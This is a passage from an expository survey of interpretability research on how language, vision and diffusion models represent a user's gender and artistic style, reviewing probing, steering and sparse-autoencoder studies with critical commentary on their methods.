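Users may never mention their gender in a conversation, so a model that represents it has to infer it from other cues. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared two such cues, phrasing and names. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used phrasing that linguists have found is more common among women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other avoided these and was more direct. In a further experiment, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name.

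They then trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 28 layers:

| What the probe had to identify | Best accuracy | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Women- or men-associated phrasing | 98.8% | 5 |
| Gender of the sign-off name | 71.7% | 5 |

When emails and job applications used phrasing associated with women, four models generally replied in plainer language, and GPT-4's replies were less formal. The sign-off name had almost no effect on the replies. Van Koevering and Field infer that the model encodes the gender of the name but does not use it when writing.

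The gap between 98.8% and 71.7% may be due in large part to the researchers averaging the activations over all the words in a prompt before training the probes. The rewriting changes words throughout a prompt, while a name is only one or two words, so averaging dilutes the name's effect. A probe on the activations at the name itself might do much better. Even the 71.7% may overstate how general the representation is, because there were only ten names per gender and the same names could appear in both the training and test prompts.

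The phrasing probe may not detect gender either, since it could reach 98.8% by detecting "maybe" and "we", or other habits of GPT-4's rewriting. Van Koevering and Field suggest that the model may use phrasing as a proxy for gender, partly because both probes work best at layer 5. But they describe the two representations as largely separate within that layer. A better test of the proxy idea would be to train a probe on names and see whether it classifies phrasing.

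Their interventions leave the same doubt. Replacing the activations for one phrasing with those for the other changed the model's predictions most when done in the first eight layers, but this replaces everything that differs between the two prompts, not just gender. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction at layer 5 produced more hedging, as a direction for hedging would. Pushing beyond a narrow range made the text incoherent, so the direction apparently overlaps with others that the model needs.

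Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, came closer to testing for a representation of gender itself, because they trained a probe on one kind of cue and applied it to another. They simulated conversations with Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 in which some users stated their gender at the start and others did not. The users then asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits for six rounds. The items they asked about were either neutral or stereotypically associated with a gender, as beer is with men.

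The researchers inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is" at various points in the conversations and read the activations. They trained the probes only on the opening introductions, where accuracy reached 100%. In later rounds, stereotypical topics shifted the inferred gender in all three models, sometimes even when the user had stated a different gender. Probes trained on statements such as "I am a man" therefore also responded to hobbies, which is hard to explain if they had only memorised words from the introductions.

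Because the inserted sentence prompts the model to guess, the activations might reflect a guess made only when prompted, rather than a representation of the user that persists throughout. However, Neplenbroek and colleagues could counteract the stereotypes by pushing activations along the probe's direction towards the stated identity, so the direction does affect the model's output.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines ordinary recommendations. It finds an internal signal that is larger when cues about a user's background, such as slang or a mention of a holiday, shift the model's answers more. Removing the signal's average direction reduced the shift at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, and largely preserved its general reasoning. This is good evidence that models use inferred demographics, but the study covers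 demographic cues in general rather than gender specifically.

### How far the search method decides the answer

The strongest evidence that gender is localised comes from grammatical gender in the French recurrent networks, where removing a single unit could disrupt agreement. The evidence is mixed for the gender of people in a text, which was easy to decode linearly, but removing units changed little. The studies of the user's gender used probes and directions and did not search for single units, so they don't show how localised it is.

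This ranking may reflect differences between the networks more than differences between the kinds of gender. A recurrent network must carry the gender of *robe* through every word until it reaches *bleue*, which may make it more likely to develop a unit that stores this information. A transformer has less need for such a unit because it can access *robe* directly when it processes the adjective. Sukumaran and colleagues ask whether transformers have anything similar.

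The choice of search method can change the answer even within one model. You and colleagues also tried two older methods on the same sentences. One picks the units with the highest activations for each gender, and the other picks units that are active mainly for one gender. Each method kept the units for the requested gender and switched off those it had assigned to the other two. For Llama 3.1 on InclusiveGender, the share of words in the requested gender changed by these percentage points:

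| Requested gender | You and colleagues' method | Units active mainly for one gender | Units with the highest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | +0.89 | −0.19 | −4.37 |
| Masculine | +0.33 | −1.65 | −2.37 |
| Neutral | −0.31 | −0.63 | −10.42 |

Switching off "masculine" and "neutral" units should not remove feminine words if the labels are right. With the highest-activation method, it removed many, so either the method had mislabelled units that support feminine words or switching off the units it chose had damaged the model more generally. The methods also found gender units in different layers. In Qwen 2.5 on GCGender, the method from You and colleagues placed 1.9% of its gender units in layers 16 to 25, while the method based on how often units are active placed 41.9% there.

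The translation study's results also depended on the method. When Anthony Bau and colleagues ranked units by how well each matched a single unit in other networks, many of the top units tracked a word's position in the sentence. When they used methods that combine many units, the top results mostly identified the current word. Searching for matching single units therefore favours properties that a network can store in one unit, and can easily miss a concept such as gender if each network spreads it across its units differently.

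A fair comparison would examine all three kinds of gender in one model with the same methods. Sentences like the one about the brother and the chair would work well, because a researcher can change the noun, the relative and the user independently. For each kind, the researcher could then compare the best single unit with the best direction, and switch each off to see whether the model gets the adjective, pronoun or form of address wrong.

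## Artistic style in networks that recognise images

Artistic style is of little obvious use for classifying objects, but networks trained on that task still compute enough information about it for researchers to imitate a painter's style. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) used one such network, VGG, to repaint a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the styles of Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky.

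Their method starts from an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until it comes close to meeting two conditions. In one of the higher layers, the new image should produce the same activations as the photograph at every position, which preserves the houses and the river. In five layers spread through the network, it should also have the same Gram matrix as the painting. For units i and j, the matrix has the entry

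G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

where F_ik is the activation of unit i at position k. An entry for two different units is high if they tend to be active in the same places. Suppose that one unit responds to curved strokes and another to blue, and that the layer has only four positions:

| Picture | Unit 1 (curved strokes) | Unit 2 (blue) | G₁₁ | G₂₂ | G₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
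| Positions shuffled | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Blue moved away from the strokes | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Shuffling the positions leaves the matrix unchanged, so it does not depend on the layout of the picture. But moving the blue away from the strokes changes G₁₂, even though each unit still has the same four activations.

Style in this sense does not belong to any one unit. It is not a direction either, because each entry in the matrix is a sum of products of activations, not a weighted sum of activations. Gatys and colleagues computed the matrix outside the network, so their pictures show that VGG's activations contain information about style, but not that VGG has a representation of style or uses one to name objects. Some of this information may not come from training, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode colours and textures from networks with random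 weights.

Gatys and colleagues suggest why training a network to classify objects might teach it more about style than its labels would lead us to expect. To recognise a dog in any rendering, the network has to ignore changes in appearance, which may be easier if it represents appearance separately from content. The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

The separation of content and style is also incomplete. Usually no image exactly matches the content of one picture and the style of another, and when the researchers put most of the weight on style, the result was a texture in which the photograph was barely recognisable. The definition of style is narrow too. *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style* (2016) points out that the method treats style as visual texture, and calls similarity of style "vaguely defined". A Gram matrix can capture van Gogh's swirling strokes,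 but it is much less suited to a Baroque altarpiece, whose style depends partly on the placement of figures and light.

### Networks trained on style labels

A network trained on art historians' style labels also learns whatever else those labels cover. For *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018), Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues trained several networks to sort 76,921 paintings from WikiArt into 20 styles. The best network correctly classified 63.7% of test paintings, whereas always answering "Impressionism" would have been right for about 17%. Networks that first learned to name objects did 7 to 18 percentage points better than networks trained only on paintings, so features learned for objects are useful for recognising style.

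Elgammal and colleagues found that the networks arranged paintings roughly in order of date, even though the labels did not include dates. They ran 1,485 paintings from 1400 to 2000 through the networks and found the main directions of variation in the last hidden layer. In a version of AlexNet, a combination of the first two directions had a correlation of 0.71 with the year of the painting. When plotted along these two directions, the paintings formed a circle that ran from the Renaissance through the Baroque and Impressionism to abstract and Pop Art, which lay close to the Renaissance.

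Some correlation with date would appear by chance. If a network placed 20 equally common styles at random points on a plane, position along the best line through the plane would typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with date. The observed correlation is well above that. The labels gave no information about which styles followed which, so the network must have placed styles from neighbouring periods close together because their paintings look alike.

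Elgammal and colleagues also compared the directions with the categories of Heinrich Wölfflin, an art historian who distinguished Renaissance from Baroque art by five pairs of opposites. In a "linear" picture, for example, objects have clear outlines, while in a "painterly" one they merge into patches of light and colour. In a "planar" picture, the figures are arranged parallel to the surface, while a "recessional" one leads the eye into depth. Art historians scored 1,000 paintings on each pair. In all five networks compared, the first direction correlated most strongly with the planar/recessional pair (0.37 to 0.53) and the second with the linear/painterly pair (0.26 to 0.48).

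These correlations are consistent but modest. Even at the highest, 0.53, Wölfflin's pair accounts for only 28% of the variance along that direction. In every network, at least one of the first five directions had almost no correlation with any of the pairs. One direction in a related analysis separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism, a distinction that Wölfflin's categories do not seem to capture.

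The researchers go further and conclude that style in art history depends on a handful of factors, because fewer than about ten directions explained 95% of the variance. That number is low in large part because they added two smaller layers to each network to compress its representation. Without those layers, AlexNet needed 201 directions and ResNet 491. A classifier with 20 classes also never needs more than 19 dimensions in its last hidden layer, however many factors shape the history of art.

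Their argument that the networks cannot be relying on subject matter is weaker still. They point out that Renaissance paintings, which are mostly religious, ended up near abstract and Pop Art. This suggests that religious subjects did not determine the first two directions. But they also say that the first direction separates figurative paintings from abstract ones, and whether a painting shows people and objects at all is a matter of content.

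CLIP gives a different result on the same categories. In *WP-CLIP*, Ghildyal, Wang and Liu tested whether CLIP matched pictures better with one word of each pair, such as "linear", or with its opposite. The results had almost no correlation with people's scores (−0.06 to 0.06). After they trained CLIP further on 1,000 scored paintings, the correlations on new, computer-generated art rose to between 0.30 and 0.57.

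Despite the failure, CLIP may represent the visual differences without connecting them to the words, because few captions use "open" or "linear" in Wölfflin's sense. The improvement does not establish that CLIP already had the information, because Ghildyal and colleagues changed its weights instead of training a probe on the unchanged model. The failure is compatible with the art-style units that Goh and colleagues reported in CLIP, since names such as "watercolour" are much more common in captions.

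### Reading style with a linear map

Style and subject matter are correlated in real paintings, so the University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* combines them artificially. The researchers used a style-transfer program to render photographs of objects in the styles of 1,000 artworks, so that the same object, such as broccoli, appeared in many styles and the same style appeared on many objects.

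Researchers tested five vision transformers, including CLIP, networks trained on images alone, and a supervised classifier. Each network summarises a picture in a vector of 768 numbers. In the late layers, the picture whose vector was most similar to a given picture's had the same style less than 1% of the time. The researchers then trained a linear map from the 768 numbers to 256 to place pictures in the same style close together. With this map, the nearest picture had the same style about 88% of the time.

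Plain similarity can fail completely even when a linear map works well. Suppose a network describes each picture with two numbers, one for the object and one for the style:

| Picture | Object | Style | Distance from the first picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in style X | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog in style Y | 10 | −1 | 2 |
| Cat in style X | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The picture closest to the first is the other dog, because the object affects the distance much more than the style does. A map that keeps only the second number gives the right style every time. Style can therefore be perfectly decodable even if it hardly affects which pictures the network treats as similar.

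The probe did not remove content completely. As the researchers made it larger or applied it to deeper layers, more of its mistakes involved matching pictures of the same kind of object in different styles. A separate probe for content sometimes mistakenly matched pictures of different objects in the same style, such as broccoli and a lobster.

This work does not address whether style has its own units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested that in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Each picture they used shares its scene with 99 others and its style with another 99. They tried three ways of dividing a layer into a part for style, a part for content and a remainder. The strictest only sorts the existing units into groups. The second rotates the layer first, so each part can consist of directions across many units. The third allows almost any reversible linear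 map, so the directions for style and content no longer have to be perpendicular.

To measure the separation, they found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the style part and in the content part. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style part, divided by the share in the content part. The content ratio is the equivalent for scenes. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the results were:

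| Way of dividing the layer | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the units into groups | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotate the layer | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Even the best grouping of units that Saha and colleagues found barely separated style from content, so style in this layer is not localised in a set of units. It is still largely linearly separable. This is consistent with the rotation test by Bau and colleagues, who rotated a layer at random, because Saha and colleagues trained their rotation to separate style from content.

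The researchers found the same ordering in several other families of networks. The main exception was ResNet, where none of the three methods retrieved style well. They tested a layer near the end of each network. Earlier layers might have clearer style units, just as earlier layers in the face networks had clearer gender units.

As in the Toronto experiment, some content remained in the style part. When only the nearest neighbour counted, the style part found a picture of the same scene about 69% as often as the content part did. Much less style remained in the content part, which found the right style only 14% as often as the style part did.

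Saha and colleagues show that style is decodable and distributed in image networks, but not whether the networks use it. They did not remove the style part to see whether a network's answers changed, although they ran this kind of test on small recurrent networks. Both experiments also use stylised versions of the same scenes or objects, so "style" here mostly means colour and surface texture. A photograph of broccoli with the colours and strokes of a Baroque painting, for example, still lacks a Baroque composition. Further tests by Saha and colleagues confirmed that their style part follows texture and their content part follows shape.

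### Whether image-only networks suppress style

In *StyleDecoupler*, Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue that, because of their training tasks, networks trained on images alone suppress style, while networks trained on images and text keep it. DINOv2, an image-only network, learns to give similar activations to altered versions of the same picture, which encourages it to ignore appearance. CLIP, which is trained on images and text, learns to match pictures with captions, which sometimes mention style.

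On WikiArt, the most similar painting was a correct match 58.4% of the time for CLIP, compared with 40.0% for DINOv2 and 45.8% for MoCo v3, which are both image-only networks. These differences fit the argument, but all three figures come from plain similarity. In the Toronto experiment, plain similarity in late layers did not reveal style in either CLIP or the image-only networks, and a linear probe improved the results for all of them. "Suppress" is therefore too strong if it means the information is gone. Image-only training may only reduce how much style affects similarity.

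The gap between 40% on WikiArt and less than 1% in Toronto also shows how easily recognition of content can be mistaken for recognition of style. An artist or school often returns to the same subjects, so a network that detects only water lilies will find many paintings by Monet. The Toronto pictures remove this advantage because every object appears in many styles. CLIP's higher score on WikiArt might partly reflect better recognition of these recurring subjects.

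Jia and colleagues built a method on their claim. The method treats DINOv2's activations as a description of content and subtracts them from CLIP's. Most of the improvement came from adding written descriptions of style from a language model, which raised the WikiArt score from 58.4% to 62.1%. Subtracting the DINOv2 activations then raised it only to 63.6%. The researchers had also first trained DINOv2 to match captions, so it was no longer an image-only network when they used it.

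Language processing can also weaken a model's representation of style. *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* traces style and content through the layers of a large model that answers questions about pictures. The part that processes the image preserves style well while strengthening its representation of content. The language part then strengthens content further and weakens style. Prompts can shift the balance slightly, but content still dominates the deeper layers. Captions may still help an image network learn style during training, even if a language model that later processes the picture mainly represents its content.

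### The concepts behind a model's answer

When such a model names a style, researchers can look for the features that lead to its answer. A team of computer scientists and art historians did this for several models and gave the most detailed results for Qwen3. They used WikiArt paintings from five styles: Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism. Qwen3 named the correct style for 71% of the paintings, compared with 20% for guessing. It did best on the Northern Renaissance (91%) and worst on Rococo (51%).

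The team cut the paintings into patches and recorded the model's activations for each patch. They then looked for a list of directions that could rebuild all the activations:

Z ≈ UV

Each column of Z contains the activations for one patch. Each column of U is a direction, which the team calls a concept, and V gives the strength of every concept in every patch. With 128 concepts, the reconstruction error in a late layer was about 5%, and about 29 concepts were active at once on average. The result resembles a sparse autoencoder's list of features but is much shorter.

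A linear probe could predict which style Qwen3 would name for a patch, correctly or not, from the strengths of the model's concepts with up to 95% accuracy. Eight concepts were enough for 89%, but accuracy fell to 59% when the team recorded only whether each of eight concepts was active, and not how strongly. The probe's best results came from the final layers, where much of the model's answer is probably already fixed, so high accuracy there is less surprising than it would be in an early layer.

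To test whether the model uses these concepts, the team subtracted one concept at a time from the activations and measured how the probability of each style name changed. They compared each change with the effect of removing ten random directions of the same size. Removing a concept tended to lower a style's probability more when the probe gave that concept a higher weight for that style (the rank correlation between weight and change was −0.71). This is better evidence that the model uses the concepts than the probe's accuracy is, and several of the gender experiments lacked a random control like this one.

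The team also blurred parts of whole paintings. Blurring the parts that matched the most important concepts lowered accuracy significantly more than blurring random parts. In one Romantic painting, the important parts were a ship, the blue water and some birds. Blurring such parts removes the brushwork along with the subject, so the test cannot show which of the two the model relied on.

The prompt asked the model to identify the style from a list of five, so the concepts describe how the model represents a picture while choosing between those names. It might not separate Baroque from Rococo if a user asked about something else. Like CLIP, the model also learned from text that contains the names of styles, so it did not discover the styles without labels.

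### How art historians judged the concepts

Six art historians then examined the concepts without seeing any automatic labels. For each one, three of them looked at 24 patches and rated how well the patches belonged together on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 14 | 21 | 33 | 43 | 17 |

The team counted a concept as coherent if its rating was at least 3, and 93 of the 128 concepts (73%) met that threshold. A rating of 3 meant only that the patches had some elements in common. Sixty concepts (47%) were rated at least 4. The historians' ratings agreed moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

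In a second test, the historians named the style of each of 50 paintings before seeing the model's answer. They then judged whether three concepts per painting were relevant to the style the model had named. Some concepts were important to the model's answer and others were chosen at random, but the historians did not know which were which. They considered 22 of the 75 important concepts (29%) irrelevant, compared with 93% of the random ones.

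The historians also agreed only moderately on the styles themselves, again scoring 0.52. If they chose the five styles about equally often, two historians would have named the same style for about 62% of the paintings. By the same estimate, a typical historian agreed with WikiArt's label about 64% of the time. The team had selected the paintings so that the model's answer matched WikiArt's label for 70% of them. The model therefore matched the labels about as well as the historians did, perhaps partly because the labels were in its training data.

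Two kinds of mismatch explain why the historians rejected many of the concepts. The first is the model's reliance on subject matter. The model associated trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. Romantic painters painted many forests, so this association helps the model choose among five styles, but a forest does not make a painting Romantic. The same problem could make it hard to separate style from gender. In one concept, all the strongest patches came from Rococo paintings, and most of these patches showed details of women. A researcher might label it a Rococo feature or a "woman" feature, depending on whether they looked only at the style labels or only at the figures.

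The second mismatch involves concepts that combine several themes. One concept consisted mainly of black-and-white prints, especially Gustave Doré's illustrations of Dante. The model used it to classify *The Garland*, a colour painting by Dante Gabriel Rossetti, as Romantic. The historians did not see the connection at first, but it made sense to them once they considered the other active concepts. The model also used the concept when it wrongly classified Bruegel's *The Triumph of Death* as Baroque.

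The team distinguishes such concepts from polysemantic units because every patch combines the same elements of form and subject. The prints show scenes of hell with strong contrasts of light and dark, and the model may use the contrasts for one painting and the subject for the next. A single label such as "Romantic engraving" would therefore fit the concept's strongest examples without explaining its effect.

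### Features named from curators' texts

Walton and Harth (2026), in *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent*, use museum texts to name a network's features. They trained a vision transformer on 39,353 paintings and decomposed its output into 1,000 features, so that the sum of a few features approximates the output for each painting. For each feature, they collected the titles of the 40 closest paintings and any curators' descriptions. One language model scored passages from these texts for usefulness, and another used the highest-scoring passages to write a label for the feature.

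Feature 6 corresponds to landscapes with low horizons and billowing clouds. Its four strongest examples are by Aelbert Cuyp, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter, and Richard Wilson, an eighteenth-century Welsh painter who collected Cuyp's work. The feature spans periods and countries, which fits the idea that a style consists of elements that other styles share. But it combines composition (the low horizon) with subject matter (the clouds).

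The labels probably make the features seem more stylistic than they are. Walton and Harth told the language model to give high scores to passages about line, colour, light and texture, and low scores to most passages about a painting's story or symbolism. A feature that responded to saints could therefore receive a label about drapery if the curators had mentioned the saints' robes. When the system described Magritte's painting of a pipe on a plain background, it compared the background to a wide sky above a low horizon. This comparison seems to come from the landscapes used to produce the labels rather than from Magritte's picture.

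The features are not emergent either, because Walton and Harth trained the network to reproduce, from the picture alone, a vector that also encoded the painting's date, period, culture, artist and description. In Feature 6, the part that corresponds to the description has the most weight. The system is useful for finding paintings with shared elements, but it cannot show which of those elements a network would learn without the texts.

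### Whether "Baroque" has a place of its own

The clearest case of a network representing Baroque separately comes from networks trained on style labels. Elgammal and colleagues divided the activations in VGG's last hidden layer into seven components that were as independent as possible. One aligned with Baroque, and others with the Renaissance, Cubism, Post-Impressionism and abstract art. But these networks had an output for Baroque, and the last hidden layer was used only to compute the outputs, so a direction for Baroque there is close to a copy of the training label.

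In Qwen3, most concepts do not belong to one style. The team measured how many styles a concept effectively covers with

exp(−Σ p log p)

where p is the share of the concept's patches that come from each style. A concept found only in Baroque paintings scores 1, one split equally between Baroque and Rococo scores 2, and one spread evenly over all five styles scores 5. The averages for lists of 128 concepts were:

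| Layer | By WikiArt's labels | By the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

A typical concept covers about three and a half of the five styles according to WikiArt's labels, and this hardly changes with depth. But when styles are assigned by the model's own answers, the concepts become more specific in the later layers. These layers seem to organise the picture increasingly around the model's eventual answer, without forming features that better separate the styles WikiArt assigns.

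The method makes this result more likely in two ways. Longer lists contain narrower concepts, and with 512 concepts the average by WikiArt's labels in layer 30 falls to 2.8. Cutting paintings into patches also hides anything that depends on the whole canvas, so a feature for Baroque composition could exist without appearing in the list. When the team used 32 concepts taken from whole paintings, an art historian found that the largest group were characteristic of a particular style. Concepts from patches were mostly united by form or subject matter.

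The evidence so far suggests that recognition networks assemble "Baroque" from parts, such as contrasts of light, kinds of brushwork and typical subjects, most of which also occur in other styles. A network trained to label paintings by style has something closer to a single direction for Baroque near its output. In networks trained only to name objects, experiments have separated colour and texture from content, but none has found a direction for Baroque that holds across different subjects.

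## Artistic style in networks that generate images

Researchers can test whether an image-generating network represents style by changing part of the network and checking whether the colours and brushwork change while the subject stays the same. Bau and colleagues ran this kind of test on content by switching off the units for trees in a network that generates church scenes. Most experiments on style use diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that makes a picture from a written prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh".

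### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As t increases, α_t falls towards zero, so x_t goes from an almost clean picture to pure noise. A network called the denoiser takes x_t, t and the picture's caption c, and learns to predict the noise by minimising ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖². To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, typically take tens of steps. SDXL Turbo, a faster version of the larger model SDXL, takes between one and four.

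Two other networks work with the denoiser. A text encoder, often CLIP's, turns the prompt into vectors, and a decoder turns the denoiser's compressed result into a full picture. The prompt influences the picture through the denoiser's cross-attention layers, in which each position in the picture draws on the vectors for the words. Many models also exaggerate this influence by predicting the noise both with and without the prompt:

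ε̂ = ε(prompt) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

An experimenter can therefore intervene in the text encoder, in the layers that read the prompt, or in the denoiser's other activations, either at every denoising step or only at some.

### Tracing style through Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for layers of Stable Diffusion that could restore a lost style. They ran the model normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the vector for a name such as "Van Gogh", which removed the style from the picture. They then copied one layer's activations from the normal run into the noisy run. The prompts combined 80 objects with the names of six artists and the word "baroque". They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt.

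The layers that could restore style were spread across the denoiser. The first self-attention layer, in which positions in the picture exchange information, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layers were not important by this test. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer could restore style, and only at the last word of the artist's name. The same layer also restored objects, colours and actions at the last word of the relevant phrase, so it seems to process whatever the prompt names, not just style.

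A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, reversed the test and looked for layers whose change was enough to remove a style. They gave most cross-attention layers the full prompt, but gave a few neighbouring layers a version without the artist's name. They then searched for the smallest group of layers that made the style disappear, and did the same for objects and for facts, such as who the British monarch is. Each group had between two and five layers, starting at these positions:

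| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the change, and confirmed in 92.58% of cases that the attribute had changed. This figure combines results for style, objects and facts, and it does not measure whether the rest of the picture stayed the same.

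The two studies test different things, so their apparently conflicting results on cross-attention may be compatible. If two layers each supply half of a style, restoring only one may not bring the style back, but withholding the artist's name from both removes it.

The table also shows that a group of layers that controls style may control other things too. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, style and objects start at the same layer. In SDXL, style starts at the same layer as factual knowledge, such as whose face to draw when the prompt asks for the monarch. In a fifth model, DeepFloyd, the position varied with the prompt. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on pictures from another generator, yet its positions match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues infer that the position depends more on a model's architecture than on its training pictures.

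They also looked for single units in the style layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked 1,280 units by how much their activations differed between prompts with and without a particular artist, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off 50 or 100 units removed the style from the pictures, more completely with 100, but also lowered their quality. The researchers suggest that these units also carry information about other visual attributes.

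These units respond to Van Gogh's name, unlike the style units a recognition network might have, which would respond to the image. The researchers took them from the part of cross-attention that multiplies the prompt's vectors by a matrix of weights, so their activations depend only on the words and would be the same whether or not the image being generated had swirling strokes. The denoiser produces the strokes later in its computation.

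### Separate blocks for content and style

SDXL groups its cross-attention layers into larger blocks. *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024) reports that the second and fourth of these blocks have the most influence on content and the fifth on style, although the test used colour as a stand-in for style. The method then learns from a single reference picture by training small corrections to the weights of a content block and the style block. If W is a block's original weight matrix, the corrected matrix is

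W′ = W + BA

where A and B are two thin matrices. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, A and B might contain 8,000 numbers in total instead of a million. Users can then combine the style correction from one picture with the content correction from another.

The separation is only approximate. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) finds that B-LoRA cannot recover a subject free of its reference picture's style, which suggests that the content block also absorbs some style. The supplement to *UnZipLoRA* (2025) adds that one block is enough for simple pictures but not for finely detailed ones, and UnZipLoRA's own method spreads style over a group of blocks. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) tries to divide content further, into subject and background. Its test prompts for the subject differ only in the words "woman" and "man", so a figure's perceived gender counts as content in that test.

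*SplitFlux* (2025) reports a much cleaner separation in FLUX, a newer model with a 57-block transformer. The experiment gives some blocks a second prompt and measures how often the finished picture follows that prompt's content or style, using an object detector for content and a vision-language model for style.

| Blocks given the second prompt | Content follows it | Style follows it |
|---|---|---|
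| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

This is the clearest evidence that an intervention can change style without changing content. But the style region covers 28 blocks, nearly half the network, so style is only loosely localised. The first row also does not rule out that the first 19 blocks affect style, because the later blocks still receive the original prompt and may override them.

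Alternatively, the later blocks may affect style because they come last, without representing style as a separate concept. If the earlier blocks have already fixed the objects and their positions, a change in the later blocks can affect only what is not yet fixed, such as colour and surface texture.

### Sparse features that change style

Prompt swaps show which layers matter. To find out what those layers represent, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of diffusion models. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained them on four of SDXL Turbo's 11 blocks, using pictures generated from 1.5 million prompts. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features per block.

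To test the features, the researchers generated two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They found the features whose share of the total activation differed most between the two. They then regenerated the second picture, subtracting some of its own features and adding some from the first. They did this for nine kinds of edit, including changes of style, which they tested on 47 pairs.

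Most of the features selected for edits of style, colour, material and background came from a block called up.0.1. For the other edits, most came from the preceding block, up.0.0. These counts show where the two pictures' features differed, not how much each block affected the result. Features from a third block, down.2.1, had strong effects when the researchers edited pictures by hand, although the selection procedure rarely picked them.

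Surkov and colleagues scored the edits by how well the new picture matched its intended prompt and how much it differed from the original. For the same amount of visual change, edits made with sparse features matched the prompt better than edits made with single units for every kind of edit except deleting an object. This test is good for local edits, such as adding a hat, but weaker for style, because a new style changes the whole picture and the measure of visual change cannot show whether the subject has been preserved.

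The three searches in SDXL and SDXL Turbo seem to have located style in the same place. If layers are counted in the order a picture passes through them, the SDXL layers from 45 onwards that Basu and colleagues linked to style fall inside up.0.1, which also appears to be B-LoRA's fifth block. The layers they linked to objects fall inside down.2.1, which appears to be B-LoRA's second block. The agreement is encouraging, but all three searches compared pictures made from different prompts, so they could all have found where the prompt's words about style take effect.

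Sparse features have been harder to use in FLUX. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the model, and mostly studied layer 18 of its first group of blocks (*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, 2025). They added a feature's direction to part of the picture during only the first five of seven denoising steps, because adding it at every step left visible flaws. A feature for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but had no effect when the prompt was "A person".

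Shabalin and colleagues conclude that a feature has an effect only if it fits what the earlier layers have produced. The *SplitFlux* results suggest another possible reason. Layer 18 comes before the blocks where a new prompt changes style, so the later blocks may restore the style that fits the original prompt.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested many more directions, though for local appearance instead of the style of a whole picture. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two fast transformer generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They described each feature by the picture patches that activated it most, using a model that places pictures and words in the same space. To make a dress red, for example, they subtracted the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and picked the feature closest to the result. They then added that feature's direction at every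 denoising step, but only inside the outline of the dress.

The researchers tested 100 changes in ten settings each, covering colour, material, pattern, local appearance and local shape or state. Steering along a single direction achieved up to 86% of the improvement they got from using activations from a picture that already had the desired look. This figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best steering strength for each case afterwards. Stronger steering could also damage the area around the target. In one example, doubling the strength did not improve the target's match to the desired look but nearly doubled the visual change outside the target.

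### When style appears

Style may also form at a particular stage of generation, since a diffusion model builds its picture over many steps. Surkov and colleagues cite earlier work that found layout forms first, then content, and finally material and style. They see a similar order across the blocks of SDXL Turbo, even though it can make a picture in a single step. In FLUX, too, the blocks that control content come before those that control style.

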